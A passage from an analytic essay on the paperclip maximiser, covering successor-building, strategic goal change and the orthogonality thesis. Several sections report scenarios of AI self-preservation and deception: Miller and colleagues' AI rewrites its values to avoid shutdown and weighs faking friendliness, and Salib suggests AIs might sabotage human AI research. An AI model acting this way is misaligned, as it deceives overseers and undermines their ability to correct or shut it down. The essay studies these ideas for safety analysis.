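Watching the successor at work would be better, but the successor's own successors might make most of the paperclips. Predicting ability poses a similar problem. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code, and find that an agent's score on a programming benchmark doesn't reliably indicate how much its later versions will improve. They propose a measure based on the *clade*, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. To test whether a whole clade valued paperclips, a paperclip maximiser would have to build the descendants first.

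## Would it refuse to build a successor it could not control?

If a paperclip maximiser can't be sure that a more capable successor will want paperclips, it might do better not to build one. Many people think humans should avoid building superintelligent machines for much the same reason. An economist and a law professor have each used this parallel to argue that Bostrom's paperclip maximiser might choose to stay weak.

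### An economy of theft

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, posted his version, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, in 2017, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued it as a working paper the next year. Gans (2018) starts from a "jungle economy", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without losing anything, and the weak can't band together. If an AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, the only stable outcome is that it owns everything.

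That result is hardly surprising, so Gans asks how the AI would become so strong. It starts with a strength of zero because its makers gave it a goal but no special means of seizing resources. It can use resources to gain strength, which lets it take more resources.

For example, suppose people hold 100 units of resources, spread evenly from the weakest person (strength 0) to the strongest (strength 1). An AI of strength s can then take 100s units. If reaching that strength uses 40s² units, the AI should increase its strength to 1, where it takes 100 units, uses 40 and has 60 left for paperclips. If it uses 100s² units, the AI should stop at 0.5, where it takes 50 units, uses 25 and leaves the stronger half of humanity alone. Gans proves that the AI will aim to take everything if the next person's resources are always greater than the resources needed to gain the extra strength to take them.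 The AI must also be able to gain that strength using what it has already taken from weaker people.

So far the AI has improved itself directly. Gans now replaces this with two assumptions:

1. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that have specialised goals.
2. Gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

The paperclip AI might switch on a research AI to find a way of turning wood into usable metal, or a power AI to seize buildings and demolish them for their metal. The power AI wants only power, so once it was stronger than the paperclip AI, it would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to get stronger still. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it leaves the power AI off and makes the paperclips it can without it. It does switch on the research AI, which has no means of taking anything and would itself refuse to create a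 power AI. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get resources only through voluntary trade, so its existence couldn't make people worse off.

This follows from the assumptions, but they are very strong. Gans defends the first by arguing that specialists improve faster than generalists. Even if they do, his proof requires specialists to be the only route to power. A paperclip AI that could slowly build up its own strength would not need a dangerous assistant. Gans accepts that his result fails for an "integrated" AI that can improve itself while committing its later self to its original goal. He leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

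Gans also assumes that the power AI has a different goal from its maker. If the paperclip AI could give it the utility function U = N, the two would have no conflict. Gans considers a power AI whose goal is to collect resources and hand them over, but argues that it could never be certain it had finished and that switching itself off would be irreversible. It might therefore keep gathering power with resources its maker wanted for paperclips. Even then, if it kept a third of the world as insurance and handed over the rest, a maker that had owned one workshop would gain enormously.

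### Bending and casting

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, tries to do without Gans's assumptions. He posted an earlier version in May 2023.

As Salib describes it, the usual case for fearing advanced AI combines the orthogonality thesis with two other premises: most final goals make resources and survival useful, and it is hard to give a machine the goal you intend. The same argument applies when the builder is itself an AI. In Salib's example, a paperclip AI builds a stronger AI to collect the world's steel, and the stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware that the paperclip AI runs on.

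The paperclip AI could try to give its successor the same goal it has. Salib points out that this might backfire if the goal is to maximise the paperclips that the AI itself makes. A successor with the same goal would try to maximise its own output, so the two would compete for wire. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. But U = N counts every paperclip, whoever makes it, and Salib acknowledges in a footnote that two AIs with this kind of goal would want the same thing.

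His other objection is harder to avoid. Training that rewards an AI for making paperclips might leave it valuing something that goes along with making them, such as bending metal into the right shape. Suppose this AI trains a successor using the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient than bending them. The successor may come to value casting for its own sake. The people who wanted paperclips would be pleased with it, but the first AI would regard it as a failure because it doesn't value bending.

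Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a system for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training, there were always fewer keys than chests. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the system still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

The AI that values bending isn't a paperclip maximiser. But an agent that came out of training with paperclips as its goal would have the same difficulty, because copying the rule its makers used to reward it wouldn't copy the goal that training produced.

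Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising that an improved version might not share its goals, and making sure that it does. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, since most people can follow the argument, few can improve on the best existing AI systems, and nobody knows how to guarantee their goals. If AIs gain the abilities in that order, they will see the danger before they can improve themselves, and will wait until they can make sure an improved version shares their goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Developers may not let them wait, since they already use their models to help build the next ones.

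On Lawfare's podcast, Salib said more mildly that if AIs can recognise the risk first, the danger of runaway self-improvement is "somewhat lower" than in the standard story. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, a forum post, also expects AIs to need a way to keep their goals as they improve. Its author is unsure whether they will look for one as soon as they understand their own situation, or only after they have far surpassed people.

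An agent could also recognise the risk and still take it. Salib argues that the risk is easy to see, citing as evidence that most people can see it, but people are building more capable AI anyway.

### Working out the odds

In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, a Digitopoly blog post about his paper, Gans writes that the paperclip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of solving the control problem before it improved itself. But an agent that maximises expected utility takes a risk whenever doing so gives a better result on average.

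Let 1 stand for the number of paperclips the agent would make without a successor. With probability p, the successor shares its goal and makes k times as many. Otherwise, the successor wants something else and leaves the agent with a fraction, r, of what it would have made alone. The agent should build the successor if

pk + (1 − p)r > 1

When k is more than 1 and r is less than 1, this means that p must exceed (1 − r)/(k − r). The table gives this minimum for some invented values of k and r:

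| Output if the successor shares the goal (k) | Minimum p if failure leaves nothing (r = 0) | Minimum p if failure leaves half (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 1.58 | 63% | 46% |
| 1.05 | 95% | 91% |

If k is 1,000 and r is 0, a 1% chance of shared goals is more than enough for the agent to build the successor. The expected output is ten times what the agent would make alone, although it will probably end up with no paperclips at all. Gans's result is the case where p and r are both 0, so the expected output is zero and the agent refuses.

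The third row describes an agent that is already powerful. Suppose it could secure 60% of the resources within reach by itself, and a successor with the same goal could secure 95%. Then k is 95/60, or about 1.58, and the agent should refuse to build the successor unless it is at least 63% sure that the successor would share its goal.

So agents with little to lose have the most reason to gamble. Gans's paperclip AI starts with no power, and a successor might give it the resources of a planet. That makes k enormous, so it should switch on a stronger AI unless the chance that the two share a goal is very close to zero. An AI that already controlled nearly all of the planet's resources would be much more careful.

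Repeating these gambles can also make ruin almost certain. Suppose the agent builds a successor with k = 1,000, p = 1% and r = 0, and each successor that still wants paperclips takes the same gamble. After five generations, the expected output is 100,000 times the original, but the chance that the latest machine still wants paperclips is one in ten billion. An agent with U = N would approve of the whole series. It would stop only when there was too little left to gain, for instance because its successors had run out of matter.

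Other utility functions make the agent more cautious. If an agent with the bounded function U = N/(N + 1,000,000) could make a million paperclips alone, p would have to be just over 50% for it to build the successor with k = 1,000.

The agent also has to estimate p, and it could be wrong. One commenter in *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, a LessWrong discussion of a similar argument, suggests that an AI might be as overconfident as people are. Even a careful agent could misjudge p when k is large. If k is 1,000, it would have to distinguish a chance of one in 500 from one in 5,000, and it may not have evidence precise enough to do that.

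### Safer ways to grow

The agent could become more capable without building an unfamiliar mind, by running more copies of itself or moving to faster computers. Copies of an agent with U = N all want the same paperclips, so p is close to 1 and even a small gain is worth having.

Salib replies that large groups, such as governments and companies, often behave in ways that none of their members intended. He accepts that better hardware is a fairly low-risk improvement, but thinks the gains would be limited and that people might notice an AI building a chip factory. He adds that a much faster mind might develop new priorities, because its best ways of solving problems would change. This last worry seems weaker for an agent whose final goal is explicit, because running faster would change how it gets wire but not its reason for wanting it.

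Another suggestion in the LessWrong discussion is that an AI could improve only the parts of itself unrelated to its values. A sceptic there asks how it would know which parts those are if it didn't know where its values were. Telling them apart may be easy in the workshop, since the agent could give itself a better catalogue of wire suppliers without changing its goal. It would be much harder to tell which parts of a large neural network were safe to change.

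The agent could also experiment. A reply in *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement) argues that an AI could model and inspect itself, and test copies of itself, far better than people can. Salib, writing as petersalib on the Alignment Forum, doubts that an AI could reliably catch a change in its values just before it happened. If it noticed too late, the changed version would want to keep its new values and refuse to change back. The original could keep running and control the copy's power supply, but this would help only while the copy was too weak to take that control away.

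Safe improvements also make risky ones less attractive. In the calculation, 1 stands for what the agent could make without the successor, including what it could make with copies of itself and faster computers. If these alone would take it from one workshop to 60% of everything within reach, it moves from the first row of the table to the third. It would then be far more careful about successors, but it might already be powerful enough to do the harm Bostrom described.

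### Waiting for better odds

An agent that is willing to gamble may still prefer to wait, because waiting could give it time to raise p. Suppose studying the problem would double p from 30% to 60%, but the agent faced a 10% chance each year of being shut down for good. If r is 0 and we ignore anything the agent makes in the meantime, six years of study would be worth it, but seven would not. This holds for any value of k, so even an agent that would accept a 1% chance has a reason to try to improve its odds first. Salib's plateau could therefore occur as a delay, which a commenter in the LessWrong discussion calls a "speed bump".

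Salib hopes that people will learn to align AI with human goals before AIs learn to align better AIs with their own. He argues that if alignment turned out to be easy for AIs, it would probably be easy for people too. But a paperclip maximiser needs only to pass on its own, simpler goal. If it could do that before people learned to align AI with human goals, it would have no more reason to delay building a successor. If Anyone Builds It suggests that this might happen if an AI produced by training works out how to build a much more comprehensible AI that can understand itself. An AI with complicated, humane goals might have to wait longer, so caution could slow down the safer AI more than the paperclip maximiser.

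Rivals make waiting riskier. A paperclip maximiser loses just as much if somebody else's staple maker takes over as if its own successor turns out to make staples. In the earlier example, the agent could secure 60% of resources alone. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will take everything unless the agent builds its successor, refusing is worth only half as much, so the minimum p falls from 63% to about 32%.

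Salib thinks AIs might avoid such a race more easily than people can. Perhaps only a few AIs would be able to improve themselves, and they might show one another their code to prove that they would keep an agreement. He suggests they might even sabotage human research into better AI by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. They could have a further motive for this, since people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. A paperclip maximiser would not share that motive if the better model made more paperclips.

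Such an agreement would have to include every AI able to build something stronger, even those that didn't care what their successors wanted. It would also have to stop people from building stronger AIs. A person could tell a narrow AI tool to improve some machine-learning code, and the tool might have no goals to protect and so no reason to refuse. Salib considers such tools a serious danger but sets them aside because his argument is about AIs that pursue goals.

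## When would it gain by giving a successor a different value?

A paperclip maximiser usually prefers a successor that wants paperclips, because that successor will make more of them. Sometimes, though, a successor that wants something else would make more. The agent can't always get the same result by keeping its goal and behaving as that successor would, because other agents may respond to what it wants as well as to what it does. For example, Holtman's Bribal Cat hands over its cars only if the agent's utility function changes, so the agent can't get them by changing only its behaviour.

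### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. In one, the agent has wishes about its own goals, such as a wish to be moved by compassion, but a paperclip maximiser has no such wishes.

An agent also has a reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes up a lot of memory and will probably never affect a decision. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's definition of a paperclip includes a rule about paperclips made of frozen mercury, and the hardware that stores this rule contains enough metal for one paperclip. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent will ever need the rule, and having it would then save 1,000 paperclips, keeping the rule saves an expected thousandth of a paperclip. That is less than the one paperclip the agent could make from the hardware, so it should delete the rule. Its successor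 would have a slightly different utility function, but the two would almost never disagree.

The two remaining exceptions depend on other agents, and a paperclip maximiser could face both. Bostrom calls the first social signalling. If others can see an agent's goals, they can use them to predict what it will do. An agent that nobody trusts to keep a bargain will miss good deals, so it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others check that it has that goal. The second is social preferences, where others care what the agent's goals are. A rich donor who disliked single-minded machines might offer a paperclip maximiser a steel mill on condition that it came to love music.

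In a footnote, Bostrom adds a case from evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt the goal of helping the others, since this would be evidence that they had decided to help it. But he points out that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal. A paperclip maximiser therefore has a reason to change its goal only when acting as if it had changed isn't enough.

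### A promise it would want to break

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) tells a story in which a paperclip AI can't protect itself just by acting as if it had a different value. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's.) The AI reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off because its interests clash with theirs. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it no longer feared being switched off, and the programmers can work this out too.

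The AI rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires. This change is an improvement according to its original function, because a machine that makes some paperclips is better than one that makes none. The AI later gives a third of the weight to the flourishing of humanity, and makes the code for its utility function easier for people to understand. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

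Suppose the agent could eventually control 100 units of resources. If the programmers switch it off, it makes nothing. If it survives with its old goal, it makes 100 paperclips. If it changes its utility function to log p + log w, where p is paperclips and w is human welfare, it divides its resources equally and makes 50 paperclips. It should make the change unless it has a better than 50% chance of surviving with its old goal. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that its first choice would be to keep that goal, fool everyone into thinking it friendly and turn on them later. On these numbers, it should try this if it thinks the deception has a better than 50% chance of working.

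If the agent changed its function to p + w, where p is the number of paperclips and w is the programmers' welfare, it would produce only whichever took fewer resources per unit. The programmers would get nothing if that was paperclips, and the agent would stop making paperclips if it was welfare.

The agent would rather change its values as little as possible. In other examples, Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could give itself a large penalty for breaking its word. A paperclip maximiser with this penalty would keep its promises exactly and otherwise care only about paperclips. The programmers would need a promise that covered everything they valued, because the agent would be willing to sacrifice anything left out. They would be safer if the agent cared about their welfare, provided that they could define welfare better than they could draft a promise.

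### When the change is worth making

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually change its utility function only if it expects the change to be an improvement by its old function, it cares how others treat it, and others can see at least part of the new function. An agent far more powerful than everyone else has little reason to make such a change.

Agents might meet the last condition by showing one another their code, or by submitting it to a program that reports their utility functions and nothing else. This would be harder for a trained neural network whose goal isn't written in code. Its behaviour would still reveal something about what it wanted, though it could act against its own interests to mislead people.

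The change must also be hard to undo. An agent serves its old goal better by only appearing to change, so other agents will look for evidence that is hard to fake. It might also really change but leave a virus hidden near its code that will later restore the old goal. The changed agent would not want this, so in the story the AI uses considerable computing power to search for such a virus, and briefly considers destroying itself in case there is one. These precautions reduce what the agent gains by changing, as does any doubt that other agents still have.

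Being trustworthy can even be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if they can't tell which it is, they will only raid the fields around it. Suppose the AI loses 100 paperclips if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attackers learn nothing from its announcements, and it always loses 20. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then loses 100 half the time, or 50 on average.

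In another example, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it. It publicly changes its utility function so that it hates green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, and every one of them counts towards its original utility function. The plan's obvious weakness is that the changed agent will do all it can to stop the enemies.

How far an agent's values shift depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an agent with a few powerful neighbours to make some changes. They then imagine a much harsher world in which AIs must compete for the resources they need to survive. Each day, every AI meets another at random, and the two can reliably cooperate only by showing each other that they value cooperation. The more weight an AI gives to influencing others, the more resources it gets, and those that fall slightly behind die. The survivors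 keep very little of their original goals unless they can all agree on a limit. (Miller and colleagues think such cases count against a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which is a separate question.)

### Hiring a manager with other aims

In the 1980s, economists found a similar effect, which they call strategic delegation, in companies whose owners leave decisions to managers. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, show that when a company has a few competitors who know its managers' incentives, owners who care only about profit will almost never tell those managers to maximise profit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, reached much the same conclusion.

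Suppose two firms sell identical paperclips. The most that any buyer would pay for a unit is 1 more than it costs to make, and the price falls by 1 for each extra unit on the market. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm's profit is

(1 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁

where the part in brackets is the profit on each unit. Each firm chooses its output at the same time as the other. The first firm's best choice is (1 − q₂)/2, and the second firm's is (1 − q₁)/2. Both firms are doing their best when each makes 1/3, which gives each a profit of 1/9.

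Now suppose the first owner hires a manager and pays her according to the firm's profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini trace this type of contract to a 1985 paper by the economist John Vickers. (Fershtman and Judd's managers get a bonus based on sales revenue, which has the same effect when the cost of each unit is constant.) If the bonus is 1/4 a unit, the manager's best output is (1 + 1/4 − q₂)/2. She produces 1/2, and her rival, who knows about the bonus, cuts back to 1/4. The profit on each unit falls from 1/3 to 1/4, but the firm sells enough extra units to raise its total profit to 1/8.

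An owner who ran the firm personally couldn't achieve this by announcing an output of 1/2. If the rival believed the announcement and made 1/4, the owner would earn more by making only 3/8, and the rival can work this out. The AI's promise to its programmers fails for the same reason. The manager, unlike the owner, wants to make 1/2, so the rival has to expect her to do it.

The other owner can hire such a manager too. If both do so, the best bonus for each is 1/5:

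| Who offers a sales bonus | First firm's output | Second firm's output | First owner's profit | Second owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 (0.111) | 1/9 (0.111) |
| First owner only | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 (0.125) | 1/16 (0.063) |
| Both owners | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/25 (0.080) | 2/25 (0.080) |

Both owners end up worse off than if neither had offered a bonus, but if only one dropped it, that owner's profit would fall from 0.080 to about 0.071. Fanti and colleagues note that this is a prisoner's dilemma.

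A paperclip maximiser that sold some of its paperclips to buy wire could raise its profit by 12.5% if it built a successor that also valued sales and put that successor in charge of the business. If a rival did the same, both would earn 28% less than when they started.

The bonus helps the owner only if the rival knows about it. If the rival didn't know, it would go on producing 1/3, the manager would produce 11/24, and the owner's profit would be only about 0.095, which is less than with no bonus. Fershtman and Judd also assume that owners seldom change the contracts. They considered letting owners order a fixed output, but argued that owners would prefer a manager who could respond to changes in demand and costs that the owners don't observe. For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser might give its successor a different value instead of a fixed instruction.

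The best incentive depends on how the firms compete. Fershtman and Judd find that owners should discourage sales if their firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. A manager who cares less about sales will charge more, which leads the rival to charge more too, and both owners gain. So an agent would need to understand its market well to know which value to give its successor.

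Fershtman and Judd also prove that, as the number of firms grows without limit, the best incentive approaches profit alone. In the harsh world that Miller and colleagues describe, competition instead makes agents give up nearly all of their original goals. The results differ because those agents are AIs that meet in pairs, so each has a large effect on its partner, however many others there are. One firm among thousands barely affects the market, so its rivals have no reason to care what its manager wants.

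An owner also risks less than a paperclip maximiser would, because the owner still receives the profit and can eventually rewrite the contract. If the maximiser handed over everything, including control of the profits, it would have to rely on the successor to keep buying wire.

### Merging two goals

Agents may also change their values as part of a bargain. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and an equally strong thumbtack maximiser share a world with 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 40 units and give each an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each expects 30 from fighting. Dividing the resources peacefully would give each 50, but the peace would last only until one of them thought it could win a war.

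In an example from Miller and colleagues, two agents that each value only one outcome form an alliance, and both change their utility functions to give half the weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. Neither would then gain by betraying the other. Bostrom thinks that agents able to change their goals flexibly and openly could enforce deals this way.

The two allies then meet a third, more powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose fighting would leave 20 paperclips and 20 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave 70 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The allies now value the average of the number of paperclips and the number of thumbtacks, so giving in scores 35 and fighting scores 20. They give in, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. It agreed to both changes to its values, and each was an improvement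 by the utility function it had at the time.

To prevent this, Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent should agree to the first change only if it also becomes unwilling to make any later change that would be a loss by its *original* function. A better formula, such as log p + log t, where t is the number of thumbtacks, could also give some protection. The allies would then refuse any deal that left no paperclips, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero.

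### Agents that only want enough

A *satisficer* is an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. Armstrong (2011) argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser, even though it has no need to use up the planet and so sounds safer.

Suppose a satisficer has the utility function U = N and a target of 9. It will reach the target once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A maximiser with the same function would expect to make at least as many, so becoming one is also a way to reach the target. If the satisficer would otherwise need a complicated plan, and can easily rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest option.

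One reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, so she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and so expect an average of 9. Sally therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the coin toss. She wouldn't need to if she could commit to a whole strategy in advance, but she would then refuse the 9 just as a maximiser does.

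The title of Armstrong's post is a little too strong. A satisficer that can reach its target without changing has no particular reason to become a maximiser, and no reason not to, because its goal doesn't distinguish between plans that meet the target. It could also build a maximiser as a helper. Another commenter considers this the real problem, because the helper might carry on after the satisficer's target was met.

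Some readers objected that a satisficer should have a utility function that stops rising at the target. For example, its utility U could equal the number of paperclips N up to nine and stay at 9 after that. This agent would prefer 20 paperclips for certain to a 90% chance of an astronomical number, because the certain option is worth 9 to it and the gamble only 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. An agent with U = N would take the gamble, so the bounded agent has a reason not to make that agent its successor. Armstrong replied that the bounded agent is just a maximiser with a different utility function.

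The objection removes Sally's motive, since she would no longer care whether she got 9 or 10. But even the bounded agent wouldn't mind a successor that first locked nine paperclips in a safe and then tried to take over the rest of the planet, as long as this didn't put the nine at risk.

### Paperclips and the wish for paperclips

A paperclip maximiser protects its goal only as a means to more paperclips. If others would reward it for giving its successor a different goal, it has to compare how many paperclips each possible successor would make. It should prefer a successor that devotes only a quarter of its resources to paperclips if others would let that successor control more than four times the resources they would allow one that values only paperclips.

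The successor doesn't have to want paperclips. If the agent expected to make a million paperclips by itself, and a trustworthy steelmaker offered to make a billion if it stopped wanting them, it would accept. An agent whose final goal was to preserve the desire for paperclips would refuse. A paperclip maximiser would choose a universe with one paperclip that nobody wanted over a universe full of machines that wanted paperclips but had no metal to make any.

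## Does the case show that intelligence leaves goals open?

A paperclip maximiser will give up its goal if someone gives it enough paperclips in return. Becoming more intelligent seems to give it no such reason to want anything else. The orthogonality thesis extends this to minds in general, holding that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have almost any final goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, on which each point stands for a possible agent.

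The thesis is only about intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which is skill at planning and prediction. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this was irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be an excellent planner.

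The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might still not know how to give it a chosen goal. He does think an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on one island would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

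In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form is that such an agent need not be harder to create or more complicated than the difficulty of its goal requires. If a machine that wanted paperclips were much harder to build than an equally intelligent one that wanted staples, the strong form would be false, but the weak form could still be true.

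He supports the thesis by imagining an alien who pays people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning, since the best way to make paperclips doesn't depend on why anyone wants them. This is a good argument for the weak form, but it doesn't show how hard it would be to produce such a mind.

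### Possible, lasting and likely

People use the paperclip maximiser to support three claims:

1. A very intelligent agent could want only paperclips.
2. An agent that wanted only paperclips would still want them as it became more intelligent.
3. The very intelligent machines that people actually build are likely to have goals that are just as worthless to people.

The orthogonality thesis is a general version of the first claim, and the second depends on goal preservation. Suppose every upgrade had a 5% chance of replacing an agent's goal with a random one. After 50 upgrades, there would be only about an 8% chance that the agent had kept its original goal throughout. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, since any goal could occur at any level of intelligence, but you could infer very little about the agent's later goals from its original one.

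The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, follows a suggestion from Armstrong and pictures an agent's goal as moving along a path through the space of possible goals. If paths can end almost anywhere, an agent's final goal can be almost anything. If they all end at the same point, every sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually want the same thing. If there are a limited number of end points, designers would need to start the agent near a good one. The paths might also never settle. Goal preservation is a reason to expect most paths to end where they begin.

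### If moral facts could motivate

A reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 9*, describes the "motivating belief objection", which is that some true beliefs might motivate anyone who holds them. If agents acquire more true beliefs as they become more intelligent, a superintelligence would have these beliefs, so there would be some goals it couldn't have. For instance, a paperclip maximiser might discover that killing people is wrong, and this discovery might make it stop.

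In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) considers this possibility and three other difficulties: goals that refer to themselves, the messiness of human motivation, and a challenge from physics that he credits to Max Tegmark. He finds all four far from conclusive, but thinks they are a reason to be cautious about predictions based on the theory.

In his 2021 paper, Häggström says the moral version of the objection works only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" because philosophers dispute all three parts.

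Even if all three are true, people might not be safe. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom in which the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains don't produce pleasure very efficiently, so the superintelligence would kill everyone.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate. So at most 41% held both views, and the figure may be much lower if, as Dung thinks, moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

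Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not protect people. Internalists can accept that a professor might write excellent papers on ethics but feel no inclination to act on them. They deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong either.

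A defender of the objection could reply that such a machine must lack some kind of understanding, and so is not fully intelligent. Bostrom allows that an agent might reason perfectly about means and ends while lacking some faculty needed to fully grasp moral facts. Even if it did grasp them, its desire for paperclips might outweigh them. To refute his version of the thesis, a critic would have to show that an agent cannot plan well without being moved by moral facts. A paperclip maximiser would need to know what people believe about right and wrong to predict what they will do, but it could treat those beliefs as facts to plan around, like the fact that damp air rusts wire.

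One common defence of the thesis doesn't work. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable goals of this kind are possible. A paperclip maximiser would not be persuaded, by definition, but that doesn't establish that a very intelligent machine could be one.

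### Two kinds of intelligence

The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, with abilities as broad as a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so an AI with superhuman general intelligence should be able to do so too.

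Müller and Cannon imagine an AI whose goal is to win at Go. In the usual story, it realises that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To work this out, it has to think about much more than the board. They ask why it would then fail to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to assume that the AI can do the first kind of thinking but not the second.

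Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent may be *less* able to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. The AI may be able to consider the statement that killing everyone has "negative utility", but whether it should conclude that this is true depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false when the number of wins stays the same. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the AI can agree that the statement is true and still not care.

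In the workshop, the paperclip maximiser thinks about factory inspectors because they affect the number of paperclips. It can think about its own goal for the same reason, and it will ask which goal would lead to more paperclips. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and general intelligence to the general, who decides which goals matter. But their general gives up a battle to win the war, so she is still choosing means to an end, and the example gives her no reason to ask whether the war is worth winning.

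A commenter in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum discussion, makes a similar point with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suicide chess has nearly the same rules as chess but the opposite aim. However well you understand the board, you can't work out from it which of the two games you should be trying to win.

Müller and Cannon are right that an AI better than people at everything would also be better at ethics. Dung accepts that it might give the best answers to moral questions, but it could still have no desire to act on them. But people do seem to revise their final goals, so there must be some reason why an AI would not. Dung suggests that people's real final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. Or an AI's goals might come from a process independent of its reasoning, even if human goals don't.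 Häggström suspects that people try out different goals because they don't know what they want. Nobody has shown that any of these explanations is correct.

### An agent that has to learn what it wants

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, questions whether the agent could start with a finished goal. Its makers would have to decide whether staples or simulated paperclips count as paperclips, and whether an object counts if nobody could ever use it because the agent had turned all the people and paper into more paperclips. They can't settle every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks the agent would have to learn part of its goal.

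It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If the agent corrects its goal by some deeper standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, it is changing its goal arbitrarily, which isn't learning. Petersen's answer is that the agent can look for coherence. It tries to make its beliefs and the possible versions of its goal fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. He then argues as follows:

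1. To plan coherently, an agent must expect its later self to cooperate with its plans.
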